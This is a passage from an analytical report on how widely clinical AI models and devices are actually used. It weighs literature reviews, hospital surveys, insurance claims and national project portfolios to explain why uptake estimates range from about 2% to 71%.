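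A trial of 2,000 people would also often be too small, since even the Penda trial, with more than 9,000 patients, did not show conclusively whether its tool reduced treatment failure. Fewer, larger trials would make more sense, focused on the tools that could do the most harm or that doctors use most.

### How often doctors use the devices

Another reply is that many authorised devices get little use, as insurance claims suggest. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the claims of 16 million US adults with private insurance for billing codes specific to AI. Between 2018 and 2023, doctors billed for AI software 14,133 times for 8,272 patients, about one in every 1,900 of the adults studied. Use grew from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but 75% of the total came from a single service, which estimates from a CT scan how far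 a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart.

Older and larger datasets show the same concentration. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* covers 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. Only two uses of AI, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims.

Use is higher, and has grown faster, in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* counts 4,135 claims for care involving AI in 2018 and 157,956 in 2023. However, Medicare denied 52.6% of the 83,392 AI services that radiologists billed over those six years, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. About nine in ten of the accepted services were the same heart-scan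 analysis. These figures cast some doubt on one of the explanations that Abulibdeh and colleagues give for the lack of trials, that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not there is evidence that patients benefit.

If doctors rarely use most authorised devices, the lack of outcome trials affects fewer patients than readers might assume from the figure of 1,357. A better census would weight each device by the number of patients it affects, so the evidence on the heart-scan service would count for more than the evidence on hundreds of devices that hardly anyone uses.

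But claims give only a minimum count of AI use, and probably one far below the true figure. Zhang and colleagues note that their search could miss AI built into a scanner or a health record system. In the 2025 hospital survey, 55% of hospitals reported using AI to help read medical images, which is hard to reconcile with a claims rate of one insured adult in 1,900 unless most of that use goes unbilled. The claims data also stop at the end of 2023, before much of the recent growth.

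### Tools outside the census

A count of authorised devices leaves out many of the tools that hospitals use most. A note-writing scribe or a risk score in the health record system often needs no FDA authorisation, and many of the models that hospitals build themselves fall outside federal regulation. Abulibdeh and colleagues give Epic's sepsis model as a leading example of failure, but it reached hospitals as part of Epic's record software, so it would not appear in such a count.

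MedTech Dive reports that a federal rule in force since January 2025 requires health technology companies to explain how they validated their predictive tools and what they did to reduce bias. The rule covers tools that the FDA does not regulate as devices. A hospital can read this information before it starts using a model, but the rule does not require anyone to test the model on that hospital's patients.

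Leaving out these tools could make the evidence look either better or worse than it is. Several randomised trials have tested scribes, though they mainly measured doctors' time and exhaustion. The Penda trial, which had a patient-centred main outcome, tested software that was also not on the FDA's list. The census therefore omits some of the best-tested AI in healthcare, along with an unknown number of models that have no public evidence.

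There is no national figure yet for how many hospitals check their generative tools. On its 2025 survey form, the AHA (2025) asked separately what share of these tools hospitals had evaluated with their own data, for example for the usefulness of the text or bias in it. Richwine and colleagues did not report the answers in their analysis of the survey.

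## Why reviews and surveys give such different figures

Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals and its researchers have published 1,000 models, of which 20 have entered use. Seventeen of the 20 run only in the hospitals that built them, one in each. A company that sells health record software has added the other three to its product and switched them on for the 700 hospitals that use it. Ten of the 17 hospitals that built their own models buy their record software elsewhere, so 710 hospitals use AI in total. Someone who reviews the papers will correctly find that 2% of the models entered use, and someone who surveys the hospitals will correctly find that 71% of them use AI.

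Either figure can also change without the other. If researchers publish another 1,000 models that nobody uses, the first figure halves to 1%. If the company signs up 100 hospitals that had no AI, the second rises from 71% to 81%.

### Shares of models, hospitals and devices

US hospitals come close to this example. In the 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues, about seven in ten of the hospitals that used predictive AI were Epic customers. The survey did not ask how many different models these hospitals had, and a few models in Epic's software could account for a large part of the national figure.

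A low rate of uptake can also put many models into use, because researchers publish so many. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated that about 248,000 articles describing a new prediction model had appeared by 2024. They randomly sampled 10,660 records from 5.7 million search results for 1995 to 2020, found 222 that developed a model, and scaled up to about 148,000 articles for those years. They extrapolated to earlier and later years to get the rest, so the total is rough. If only 2% of those articles led to a model in use, about 5,000 such models would be in use worldwide, more than the 4,376 general hospitals in the American survey's target population.

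The finding that 0.2% of authorised AI devices have a linked trial of patient outcomes uses yet another denominator, and it does not measure use. The figure would still be 0.2% if hospitals used all 1,357 devices every day. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* points out that authorisation and clinical validation establish different things.

### How a definition moves the headline

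Two people counting the same papers can reach different figures if they define clinical use differently. Ghimire and colleagues place 4.9% of neurosurgery studies at the stage of clinical use, but most of these 52 studies only released a calculator or similar tool. In their discussion, they describe the group more carefully, as studies that either produced something a clinician could use or tested a model in practice. Counting only clearance and routine use would lower the figure to 0.3%.

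| What counts as clinical use | Neurosurgery (1,063 studies) | Adult intensive care, 2020–2024 (1,263 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| A released tool, a prospective test or routine use | 52 (4.9%) | not counted |
| A prospective test or routine use | 18 (1.7%) | 25 (2.0%) |
| Only studies in which staff could see the output | not counted | 20 (1.6%) |
| Regulatory clearance or routine use | 3 (0.3%) | not counted |

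The intensive-care figure of 2% depends less on the definition, but it too includes five silent evaluations. It is also an average across very different kinds of tool. In the data from Berkhout and colleagues, 13 of the 62 studies of software that reads images or video (21%) reached a working unit, while none of the 403 studies that predicted death did. If researchers mostly build mortality models, the overall rate will be low even if units adopt image software fairly readily.

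A review can include more studies if it defines clinical use more loosely. Yin, Ngiam and Teo (2021), in *Role of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, found 51 studies of AI that researchers had implemented in real clinical settings. Eight were experiments, including one with three radiologists and another with six pathologists, and one observational study covered a single patient. Of the 28 studies that gave the number of clinicians taking part, 17 had ten or fewer. The list also includes both trials of the InSight sepsis warning, which the intensive-care reviewers coded as clinical testing, not routine use. Yin and colleagues left out studies that only developed or validated a model, so readers cannot calculate a rate of uptake from the 51 studies.

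The definition of AI matters as much as the definition of use. In their intensive-care review, Berkhout and colleagues included a paper only if its authors called their model AI or used a synonym. The hospital survey counts a hospital as a user of predictive AI even if it has only the APACHE IV formula, but the review would exclude a paper on the same formula unless its authors used one of those terms. The neurosurgery review is closer to the survey, since 421 of its 1,063 studies used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that long predates the current interest in AI.

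### Why level 9 stays empty

No study in either intensive-care review reached level 9, the top of the readiness scale. Intensive care units could still be using AI routinely, because level 9, as van de Sande and colleagues define it, also requires an evaluation of outcomes. For a study to reach that level, a hospital has to adopt the model, keep it running, measure what happens to patients and publish the results.

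Few organisations have a reason to do all of that. A hospital that has already bought a tool gains little from writing it up, and a vendor with paying customers risks publishing a disappointing result. Researchers who want to measure outcomes will usually set up a study, so a reviewer may give their paper level 8. A tool could therefore be used in hundreds of units for ten years without anyone publishing a level 9 paper about it.

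The two reviews together cover 1,757 studies, none of them at level 9. If these studies are like a random sample of the papers that researchers write on the subject, the true share at level 9 is probably below 0.17%. At a share of 0.17%, the chance of finding none among 1,757 would be (1 − 0.0017) to the power 1,757, or about 5%. Statisticians call the shortcut for this limit the rule of three, because it is roughly three divided by the number of studies.

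The limit applies only to papers and does not show what share of tools are in routine use. The health-system survey by Poon and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. In autumn 2024, a few months after the second review's search ended, 48% of the health systems surveyed had fully deployed an early-warning tool for sepsis. Some of those tools will have run only on ordinary wards, but it would be strange if none covered an intensive care unit.

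### A snapshot and a conversion rate

The reviews report the share of papers from a given period that describe a model in a clinic. The claim that most clinical AI never leaves research is about a conversion rate, the share of a fixed group of projects that later reach routine use. In a growing field, the reviews' figure will be lower than the conversion rate, because the models that reach clinics this year date from an earlier year, when researchers were building fewer of them, but reviewers divide by this year's larger output.

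The size of the effect depends on how fast the field grows and how long deployment takes. If the number of development papers grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a share *c* of models reach a clinic after *L* years, then this year's arrivals come from papers published *L* years ago, when the annual number was smaller by a factor of *g* to the power *L*. The snapshot, which divides this year's arrivals by this year's papers, is therefore *c* divided by *g* to the power *L*.

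Berkhout and colleagues counted 184 early-stage papers in 2021 and 274 in 2023, a rise of 49% in two years, or about 22% a year. If deployment takes five years and growth continues at that rate, the annual number of early-stage papers grows by a factor of about 2.7 (1.22 to the power 5) over the delay, so a true conversion rate of 5.4% would look like 2%. The true rate behind an apparent 2% would be about 3% with a delay of two years and nearly 15% with a delay of ten.

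This calculation assumes that growth is steady, that every successful model takes equally long, and that the share of models that succeed does not change. It also assumes that each model produces one paper when a team develops it and another when it reaches a clinic. None of these assumptions is quite true, and assuming steady growth may make the correction too small. Van de Sande and colleagues counted 30 early-stage papers in 2017 and 92 in 2019. If the number for 2018 was between these, the 2023 total was three to nine times the 2018 total, and a snapshot of 2% would imply a conversion rate of 6% to 18%. That range is very rough because the two reviews did not use identical search terms.

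Berkhout and colleagues give a much higher growth rate of about 39% a year, but this is not an annual growth rate in the usual sense. The new review contains 156% more studies than the old one, and 39 is 156 divided by four. This ignores compounding and compares four years of papers with the total for the previous 29 years. The figure should therefore not be used in the calculation, where it would make the five-year correction about fivefold.

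Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* that the term "translational lag" is too generous, because many studies never included a plan for reaching the clinic. They are probably right about most of the papers. The correction for delay applies only to the minority of models that do reach the clinic, and in the main example it leaves about 95% unused. Delay alone could make a conversion rate of 50% appear as 2% in a snapshot only if deployment took about 16 years, assuming the same rate of growth. The Erasmus group's broad conclusion therefore still holds, although its 2% may be too low by a factor of two or three, or possibly more.

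### What became of 109 published models

The direct way to measure conversion is to follow a group of models after publication. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) did this in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* for 109 randomly chosen articles, published between 1995 and 2020 across all fields of medicine. All the models used regression, the standard statistical way of combining several pieces of information about a patient into a risk. The team searched for every later publication that cited the articles, which produced 5,821 records, and asked the articles' authors whether anyone had used their models in practice.

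The published record shows much the same pattern as the reviews. Researchers later validated the models from 18 articles (17%) on patients outside the original studies. They studied the effect of using the model from only one article, in two papers published six and eight years after the original. This is a single case, but it suggests that a five-year delay is a plausible assumption.

The authors replied about 34 of the 109 articles, and for 17 of those they said clinicians had used the model in ordinary practice, outside research. These 17 models were used at a median of five sites, and a quarter were used at 347 or more. Yet only four had a published external validation after development. None had a study of its impact, so a review of the literature on clinical impact would have missed all 17.

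The 50% rate among those who replied is too high an estimate for the whole group, because authors whose models are in use were probably more likely to reply. If none of the other 75 models was ever used, the rate would be 17 in 109, or 16%. If all 75 were used, it would be 84%. The true rate is more likely to be near 16%, though it could be lower still, since some authors may have overstated how widely clinicians took up their work. Arshi and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that articles with and without a reply were similar in quality and in how often the models had been validated, which is mildly reassuring.

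Even 16% is about eight times the intensive-care figure. Part of the gap is probably real, because a doctor can work out many regression scores on paper or with a web calculator, without a connection to the hospital's live data. The models had also had longer to spread, since their median publication year was 2013. The odds of use were 60% lower for each decade later an article was published. A long delay between publication and use would produce this pattern, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. The definition of use was also generous, since it included past use and use at a single site.

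The result does not necessarily apply to machine learning, and Arshi and colleagues do not claim that it does. But their random sample also included 113 articles on models built by other methods, including machine learning, which they excluded. Someone could follow up those articles in the same way, which would be more useful than another count of papers.

### Other distortions in the reviews

The number of papers can overstate or understate the number of models. Among the ten clinical trials in the first intensive-care review, two tested InSight and two more, by the same lead author, tested automatic lists of patients' problems, so the ten trials probably cover about eight tools. A single development paper, by contrast, can describe many models. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* covers 152 machine-learning papers in which researchers developed 1,429 models, more than nine per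 paper, and validated 219. If intensive-care papers are similar, and 2% of them each had one model reach a clinic, only about 0.2% of the models got that far. Counting this way would be harsh, however, because most of the other models were alternatives that the team tried and dropped before finishing the paper.

Reviews miss unpublished work, including commercial tools and research projects, and this lowers their figures. Maru (2025) followed registered machine-learning studies and found that nearly 80% of the completed ones had not disclosed their findings within three years. A reviewer who relies on publications will therefore see only part of what researchers have recently tried. The 80% figure does not measure how much deployment reviews miss, because it covers completed studies rather than tools in use.

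A review's scope can exclude the tools that hospitals are most likely to buy. Berkhout and colleagues rejected 124 papers at the last stage because the model was not meant for intensive care, among other reasons for exclusion. A hospital-wide warning system, like the one in the ward trial they mention excluding, would fall outside their scope even if it also ran in intensive care. They do not say how many of the 124 papers described a tool in a working clinic, but including 25 such papers would have doubled their count.

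Because the numbers are small, the result also depends on the judgement of a few coders. Neither intensive-care review reports how often two coders, working separately, gave a paper the same readiness level. If the coders had placed ten of the 302 external-validation papers one level too low, correcting the error would raise the share that reached a working unit from 2% to 2.8%. Errors in the other direction are equally possible. Errors of this size would not bring the rate close to 71%, but they could easily create or hide a trend from one year to the next.

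Finally, the reviews are out of date. The second intensive-care search ended two and a half years ago, in June 2024, 13 months before the review came out. The share in clinical use rose only slightly between 2020 and 2024, so a newer search would probably give a similar figure for prediction models. It might give a different figure for generative AI, which spread through hospitals mainly after June 2024.

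### Distortions in the surveys

Most problems with the hospital surveys, by contrast, make AI look more common than it is. The largest is non-response. According to Everson and colleagues, 2,253 of 4,376 hospitals returned the 2024 form. Of the 2,080 that gave a clear answer about predictive AI, 1,587 (76%) said they used it. The published figure is lower, at 71%, because the analysts gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that tend not to reply. *From exchange to action*, which uses the same survey, reports that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals are less likely to reply, possibly because they have fewer resources. These hospitals are also the least likely to have AI.

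Without the assumption that silent hospitals resemble similar ones that replied, the survey gives only a range.

| Assumption about hospitals with no clear answer | Share of all hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 |
|---|---|
| None of them use it | 36% |
| They use it as often as independent hospitals that replied (37%) | 56% |
| They resemble similar hospitals that replied (the published estimate) | 71% |
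| All of them use it | 89% |

The extremes are not realistic, but a figure in the high fifties or sixties is plausible. That is still far above 2%, so non-response cannot explain the difference between the surveys and the reviews.

The sample also contains less independent information than its size suggests, because 1,620 of the 2,080 hospitals belonged to multi-hospital systems, which may make decisions or answer the survey for several hospitals at once.

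Broad wording raises the figure further, from about 52% for machine learning alone to 71%. The 2025 survey data that Richwine and colleagues used similarly support figures from 57% for predictive AI in the record system to 81% for AI of any kind, depending on the question.

Having one person answer for each hospital could make the figure too high or too low. A chief information officer may count a model that staff ignore, but may not know about one that a single department set up or about the chatbots on doctors' own phones.

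### What each source can and cannot establish

| Source | What it counts | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| van de Sande and colleagues; Berkhout and colleagues | Papers on AI for adult intensive care | How far published studies had got when they appeared | How many of the models later entered use, or what vendors sell |
| Ghimire and colleagues | Papers on AI in neurosurgery | How few studies go beyond validation | Whether anyone uses the released or cleared tools |
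| Yin and colleagues | Papers chosen because they report a clinical setting | What kinds of tool researchers had tried by 2020 | Any rate of uptake |
| Arshi and colleagues, count of articles | Articles that develop a prediction model | The rough size of the literature | The number of distinct models, or of models in use |
| Arshi and colleagues, follow-up | 109 articles on regression models | That clinicians use some models with no published evidence of benefit | The conversion rate for machine learning |
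| Chang and colleagues; Everson and colleagues | US hospitals in 2024 | That predictive AI, broadly defined, was common | How many different models there were, or how many patients they affected |
| Richwine and colleagues | US hospitals in 2025 | That generative AI had spread widely, and for which tasks | How much staff used it, or whether it helped patients |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | AI devices authorised in the US | That few devices have a registered trial of patient outcomes | How much hospitals use the devices, or how many of them work |

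## Why projects stop before routine use

Most published clinical AI models do not reach routine use, even after a generous allowance for delay. Patients may be missing out on useful tools, or weak and exploratory work may be getting filtered out, as is normal. Berkhout and colleagues see the low uptake as a failure and list seven barriers, including poor fit with workflow, cumbersome legislation and too little funding. But they take these barriers from earlier papers, and their own review measured how few studies tested a model on outside patients or in a working unit, not why any project stopped.

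### Models that were never headed for a clinic

The same review contains some of the best evidence for ordinary sorting. The 25 studies that reached a working unit differed from the rest in their aims and countries of origin.

| | Level 5 or below (1,238 studies) | Level 6 or above (25 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting death | 33% | 0% |
| Predicting complications | 32% | 20% |
| Analysing images or video | 4% | 52% |
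| Lead author in China | 30% | 4% |
| Lead author in the US | 24% | 36% |

None of the 25 late-stage studies was about predicting death. If they had the same mix of aims as the others, about eight would have been, and the probability of finding none would be about 1 in 20,000. A likely reason is that researchers can study death without extra labelling, because hospital databases record it, but the predictions are hard to act on. A doctor who learns that a patient has a 40% risk of dying may already be doing everything possible. Software that reads a scan does a job that somebody has to do anyway, and it needs only the image, while a mortality model may need dozens of live measurements.

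China accounts for most of the difference between countries. One of its 368 studies (0.3%) reached a working unit, compared with nine of 304 from the US (3%) and 15 of 591 from everywhere else (2.5%).

Publication incentives could explain both patterns. Researchers need papers for their careers, and they can write one using the public MIMIC data without a hospital's cooperation. They may then have no ward in which to install the result. But MIMIC is open to researchers everywhere, so it can't explain the difference between countries unless Chinese teams rely on it more. Berkhout and colleagues also included only papers in English, so they would have missed a Chinese hospital that described its own system in Chinese. They did not ask researchers about their intentions, so the incentive explanation is plausible but untested.

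These groups of studies account for only part of the low rate. The share of studies reaching a working unit would rise from 2% to 2.9% without those that predicted death, to 2.7% without the Chinese studies, and to at most 4.9% without both groups. Removing the 562 MIMIC studies instead would raise it to at most 3.6%, and only if none of them was among the 25 that reached a working unit.

Other models were not good enough to go further. *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems* (Alami, Lehoux and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 232 models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course. None was fit for clinical use, and only two looked promising. Another review, of 415 models for detecting the disease, came to a similar conclusion.

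### Where the lists of barriers come from

Most lists of barriers are based on people's opinions. In *Bridging the Gap*, Peek, Capurro and colleagues (2024) found 31 recent papers on bringing AI decision support into practice. Twenty-two collected the views of clinicians and others, and only three tested whether a system could work in a real clinic. In one large review they cite, health professionals supplied 70% of the findings and managers less than 8%, although managers usually decide whether to pay for a tool.

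Published cases have a different bias, because hospitals rarely publish accounts of failed projects. Partly for this reason, *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System* included only successful ones. Successful projects show which difficulties people can overcome. To show that a difficulty causes failure, researchers would also need to know how common it was among failed projects.

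The 2024 survey by Poon and colleagues gives the clearest ranking. They asked 43 US health systems which of six barriers mattered most.

| Barrier | Health systems placing it in their top two |
|---|---|
| Immature AI tools | 77% |
| Financial concerns | 47% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 40% |
| Low use by clinicians | 17% |
| Too little in-house expertise or technology | 14% |
| Lack of support from leaders | 7% |

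This supports the sorting view, because the people choosing the tools mostly thought the tools were not ready. But the survey measures only opinion, and "immature" could mean inaccurate, unreliable or hard to install. The six options also left out poor fit with workflow, which clinicians in other studies repeatedly cite. Technology chiefs may also find it easier to blame a product than their own organisation.

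### Accuracy, data and workflow

Projects often meet their first serious obstacle when the model moves to a new hospital. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, people working in cancer care describe a commercial product that produced too many false positives in practice, even though the institution had validated it beforehand. One participant said that pathology models that did well on one group of patients performed erratically on slides from another. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* covers 13 products in a national award scheme, and some of the independent evaluators found different accuracy from what the companies had reported.

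Researchers have measured this loss of accuracy many times, but they know much less about how often it ends a project. The kidney-scan model, for example, recovered from its poor silent trial once the team found the problem with the image files.

A model also needs live data in the form it was built to use. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that six Canadian hospitals have installed to run imaging models during ordinary care. At one centre, models that read angiograms (X-ray films of the heart's arteries) completed 515 of 607 jobs, or 85%. The rest failed because the examination lacked a view that the model needed. These failures did not stop the project, and 78% of 638 ratings from clinicians were positive.

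*Bilag 1. Oversigt over signaturprojekterne*, a list of publicly funded AI projects in Denmark, includes a project to find out whether an existing algorithm for spotting sepsis and lung disease in hospital patients helped staff. The team had so much trouble collecting data in real time that the algorithm might not reach the wards without more money.

The next difficulty is getting the output to the right person when they can use it. *Bridging the Gap* describes a pilot in a Canadian emergency department where patients answered questions on a tablet and software identified their main complaint and any warning signs. The software could not send its results to the hospital's other systems, so staff had to print them and hand them to doctors, and did not always do so. Doctors also found that the software handled patients with several complaints poorly, so connecting it to the other systems would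 have solved only part of the problem.

The evidence on workflow is mostly opinion. One exception is a review, summarised by Peek and colleagues, of 48 studies of decision support in primary care. It found that human and organisational factors reduced use, while technical factors had no effect. The tools all followed rules written by experts and used no machine learning, but a separate review found that most influences on the uptake of such tools also apply to AI, so the finding probably does too, to some extent.

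Alert load is easier to measure, but a heavy one does not always stop a project. CHARTwatch sent more false alerts than the clinicians' target allowed, and the hospital kept it running.

### Approval, procurement and cost

The FDA's long list of authorised AI devices shows that regulation has not kept them off the US market. Danish projects faced the more basic question of whether a public body may run a model on people's personal data at all. *Evaluering af AI-signaturprojekter* (2024), a draft evaluation for Denmark's digital government agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, ranks legal interpretation as the second most common difficulty, after data. Several teams gave up on deploying their systems because the law did not clearly allow it. These cases come from across the public sector, not only from health.

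Unclear rules can hinder projects even when the product is lawful. NHS England reports disagreement over whether software that makes clinical administration more efficient counts as a medical device. Some evaluators also thought their work needed no research approval, then found that hospitals would not release data without it.

There is less evidence on liability. Alami and colleagues interviewed 29 people about AI at a large Canadian hospital, and the barriers they found included a lack of official guidelines from insurers and professional bodies. This worry is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that liability stopped a particular project.

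Procurement is much better documented. In 2023 NHS England began a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest scans and X-rays to 66 hospital trusts in 12 regional networks. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied the programme through interviews, meetings and documents. The networks had expected to agree contracts by November 2023, but the three that the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. The software was live in 24 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025, 18 months after the planned start.

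Some members of the selection panels did not feel confident comparing AI products, and companies sent them large amounts of technical material. Every network in the study received queries from losing bidders, and some bidders brought legal challenges. The trusts then had to connect the software to their own IT systems and complete their own governance checks. Ramsay and colleagues have firm dates for the delays, but their explanation of the causes relies mainly on what people told them and the meetings they observed. The 23 trusts that were not yet live in June 2025 were late but had not necessarily stopped.

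The programme also gives a rough idea of cost, about £320,000 per trust. This is far more than the cost of running some models, such as the one at Penda's clinics, because a hospital also has to pay for installation, training and staff time.

Health systems can find it harder to show that an AI tool was worth the money than to fund it. *CFOs struggle to prove AI's value* (Condon, 2026) cites a report by the consultancy Deloitte that many health systems lack mature ways of attributing financial gains to AI. Deloitte advises organisations on this kind of problem, so it has an interest in the finding. A finance chief who can't measure the return might cancel a useful tool or keep paying for a useless one.

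### Upkeep

A tool in routine use still needs people to maintain it. In the cancer-care interviews, one participant called a locally deployed model "a pain" to manage, and participants also described an in-house model that performed poorly compared with commercial products. Keeping such a model in use would have taken staff time and given patients a worse tool.

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a large health system where committees monitor each tool for years after launch. The committees have replaced some models with better versions and withdrawn others, and they regard both as signs that the monitoring works. Counting discontinued tools would make this health system look worse than one that never checked its tools.

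Other technology can also make a tool unnecessary. A Danish team developing AI to clean up images from low-radiation PET scans warned that new scanners might soon produce good enough images without it. Bruce (*8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, 2026) reports that US health systems have been dropping products that patients ignored or that Epic, a maker of hospital record software, had made redundant. Patients may lose nothing when a separate product closes because their hospital's record software now does the same job.

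### From pilot to scale

Many projects that get through a pilot still do not spread. In the survey by Poon and colleagues, 28 of 42 health systems were developing or piloting AI that drafts notes for nurses, one had deployed it in limited areas and none had deployed it fully. AI scribes for doctors, however, moved from pilots to wider use quickly. The survey recorded each tool's stage at a single point in time, so we can't tell from it which of the other pilots had stalled and which were new.

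Much of the 2026 evidence on stalled pilots comes from companies that sell technology or advice. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*, reports a study by Google Cloud, which sells cloud computing to hospitals. According to the study, pilots stall because of unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity. Nearly 60% of the healthcare executives surveyed had problems with integration and deployment, though they did not necessarily abandon projects as a result.

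McHugh and Higley, of the consultancy BRG, write in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (2026) that only 3% of health systems have deployed agentic AI, which is software that carries out a series of steps on its own. The technology is so new that the low figure may have little to do with failed pilots.

Pennic reports that 63% of the health systems (about 17 organisations) in a survey by KLAS and UPMC's Center for Connected Medicine lacked an advanced framework for AI strategy, which points to weak planning. Senior doctors and nurses at several large health systems similarly complain that investment is outpacing strategic discipline, in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold* (Dyrda, 2026).

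Accounts from individual health systems are more useful for understanding why a particular tool stopped, although they don't show how often tools stop. Mayo Clinic built an application that summarised patients' records from several internal sources, and began to extend its use. Mayo withdrew it after an evaluation during this expansion showed that it did not meet the clinic's standards, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Depth over breadth’*. This is a clear case of the normal weeding out of tools that fall short, and it happened after the pilot stage.

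Universal Health Services, a US hospital company, sets criteria for success before each pilot begins, so it has a recorded reason to stop if a tool misses them. Reid Health in Indiana learned to do something similar after starting with ideas that sounded interesting. Its technology chief, Muhammad Siddiqui, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?* that a tool's promise is not enough to justify starting a project.

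Some failures have more to do with how a hospital introduces a tool than with the tool itself. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio had to relaunch a chatbot for its IT service desk because the option to leave the chatbot did not work and staff had not set up the right processes around it. The hospital has also been slow to connect Copilot and ChatGPT to its files while it finishes security work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*.

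Health systems also reject some uses of AI before a pilot begins. In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026), technology leaders, including those at Mass General Brigham and Reid Health, explain their refusals. A count of failed pilots leaves out these decisions, even though rejecting an unsuitable use early takes fewer resources than piloting it first.

In England, the gap between pilot and wider use may vary by hospital. The King's Fund's *Implementation and scaling of AI in health and social care* warns that only the most digitally advanced providers may be able to use AI. Digital Health's *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* reports that an evaluation of the NHS AI Lab identified a different risk, that providers will not adopt systems that do not match their needs. Both are warnings and do not measure how often these problems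 have occurred.

### Two portfolios of projects

A better way to study why projects stop is to follow every project an organisation starts. Alami and colleagues came close to doing this at the Canadian hospital, which treats about 500,000 patients a year and had 87 AI projects between March and July 2021.

| Stage | AI projects | Other digital projects |
|---|---|---|
| Development or experiment | 64 | 11 |
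| In place or being introduced | 18 | 13 |
| Sustained use | 4 | 4 |
| Withdrawn | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 87 | 28 |

About 5% of the AI projects were in sustained use, compared with 14% of the digital projects without AI. The numbers are too small to show that AI projects do worse, and more of the AI projects were at an early stage. The count of withdrawals is also incomplete, because the hospital had reportedly paused or ended other projects that were not on its list, so the table shows how far the surviving projects had got but not how many had failed or why. ICT&health's *Inside Mayo Clinic’s 150 AI models* (2026) covers a much larger collection and reports that some of the models are in clinical use and others are still in validation or development, but it also doesn't show how many failed or why.

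The Danish evaluation has better information on projects that stopped. It covers 40 projects that a national fund supported in local and regional government between 2020 and 2022. A short version from Digitaliseringsstyrelsen lists 15% (six projects) as finished and in operation, 40% (16) as finished but not in operation, and 45% (18) as continuing. These figures would put 27% of the finished projects in operation. The full evaluation gives lower counts of continuing projects (11 in one place and 15 in another), which would make the rate 21% to 24%.

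Five of the projects that missed their deadline for going live continued with new funding, so a project that finished without going live had not always been abandoned. The fund also chose projects partly for what public bodies could learn from them. A team that discovered its data were unusable had therefore met one of the fund's aims, even if it never produced a working tool.

All six projects in operation had made financial gains. They were in fields with simpler legal questions, such as administration and the environment, where a system uses less sensitive data and does not affect anyone's rights or safety. A clinical tool is unlikely to fit this description, but the project list includes one that hospital staff had begun using by February 2023. The two documents may define operation differently, or the tool's status may have changed.

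### How many should have stopped

The project list describes 13 health projects that began in the 2020 and 2021 rounds, so readers can look at the reasons one by one.

| What had happened | Purpose of the project |
|---|---|
| Staff were using it | Predicting complications after bowel cancer surgery |
| Clinical tests or trial use | Detecting critical illness from blood and urine; warning of worsening lung disease; reading chest X-rays; reading knee X-rays |
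| Research continued | Predicting the course of prostate cancer; improving low-dose PET scans; diagnosing schizophrenia and bipolar disorder |
| Authorities had delayed or refused access to data | Supporting GPs; planning cancer treatment |
| Real-time data were hard to obtain | Detecting sepsis and lung disease |
| Forecasts were not useful | Predicting how full wards would be |
| The partners separated | Detecting anxiety and depression in heart patients |

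The last four rows contain five projects in serious difficulty. Only the ward forecasts clearly deserved to stop, because the team had built the tool and found that it did not help. One half of the lung disease project, an algorithm for heart failure, was also not ready for clinical tests, and the team appears to have paused it. The other four projects ran into trouble before anyone could find out whether the tool would help patients, so the number that should have stopped could be anywhere from one to five.

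Most stopped projects have no published fair test of the tool on local patients, and without one researchers can't conclude that stopping was justified. If a project fails because a hospital refuses access to data or runs out of money, the failure is little evidence of the model's quality. Even a poor result doesn't always mean that a team should give up, since a mistake in the image files can make a good model look useless.

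Funders could collect most of the missing information. They could ask each team to state at the start who would use the tool, what decision it would change and how well it would have to perform. When a project ended, the team would report the reason and its last test results. Funders could also pay for silent evaluations of a random sample of projects that stopped for lack of money or a buyer. The share of those tools that met their original target would give a direct estimate of how many useful tools hospitals are missing, although a full answer would also require testing whether patients benefited.

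The British government already has some of this evidence. It allocated £123 million to 86 AI technologies through its AI in Health and Care Award, and 48 awards had finished by March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Health Services* (2024). The last three were due to end in September 2026. Projects beyond the two early development phases had to submit an evaluation within a month of finishing, but the minister said the government does not release them. If it published the evaluations along with what later happened to each product, researchers could check whether the products that hospitals dropped had performed worse than the ones they kept.

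## Whether being in use shows that a tool is ready

Routine use doesn't reliably show that a tool is clinically ready, meaning that there is enough evidence that it is safe and useful in a given setting, because hospitals don't always keep the tools that work and drop the rest. Some do withdraw tools that fall short, as Mayo Clinic did with its record summaries. But one of the most widely used prediction models in US hospitals spread despite performing poorly, while far fewer places have used a warning system that reduced deaths in a large trial.

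### The Epic sepsis model

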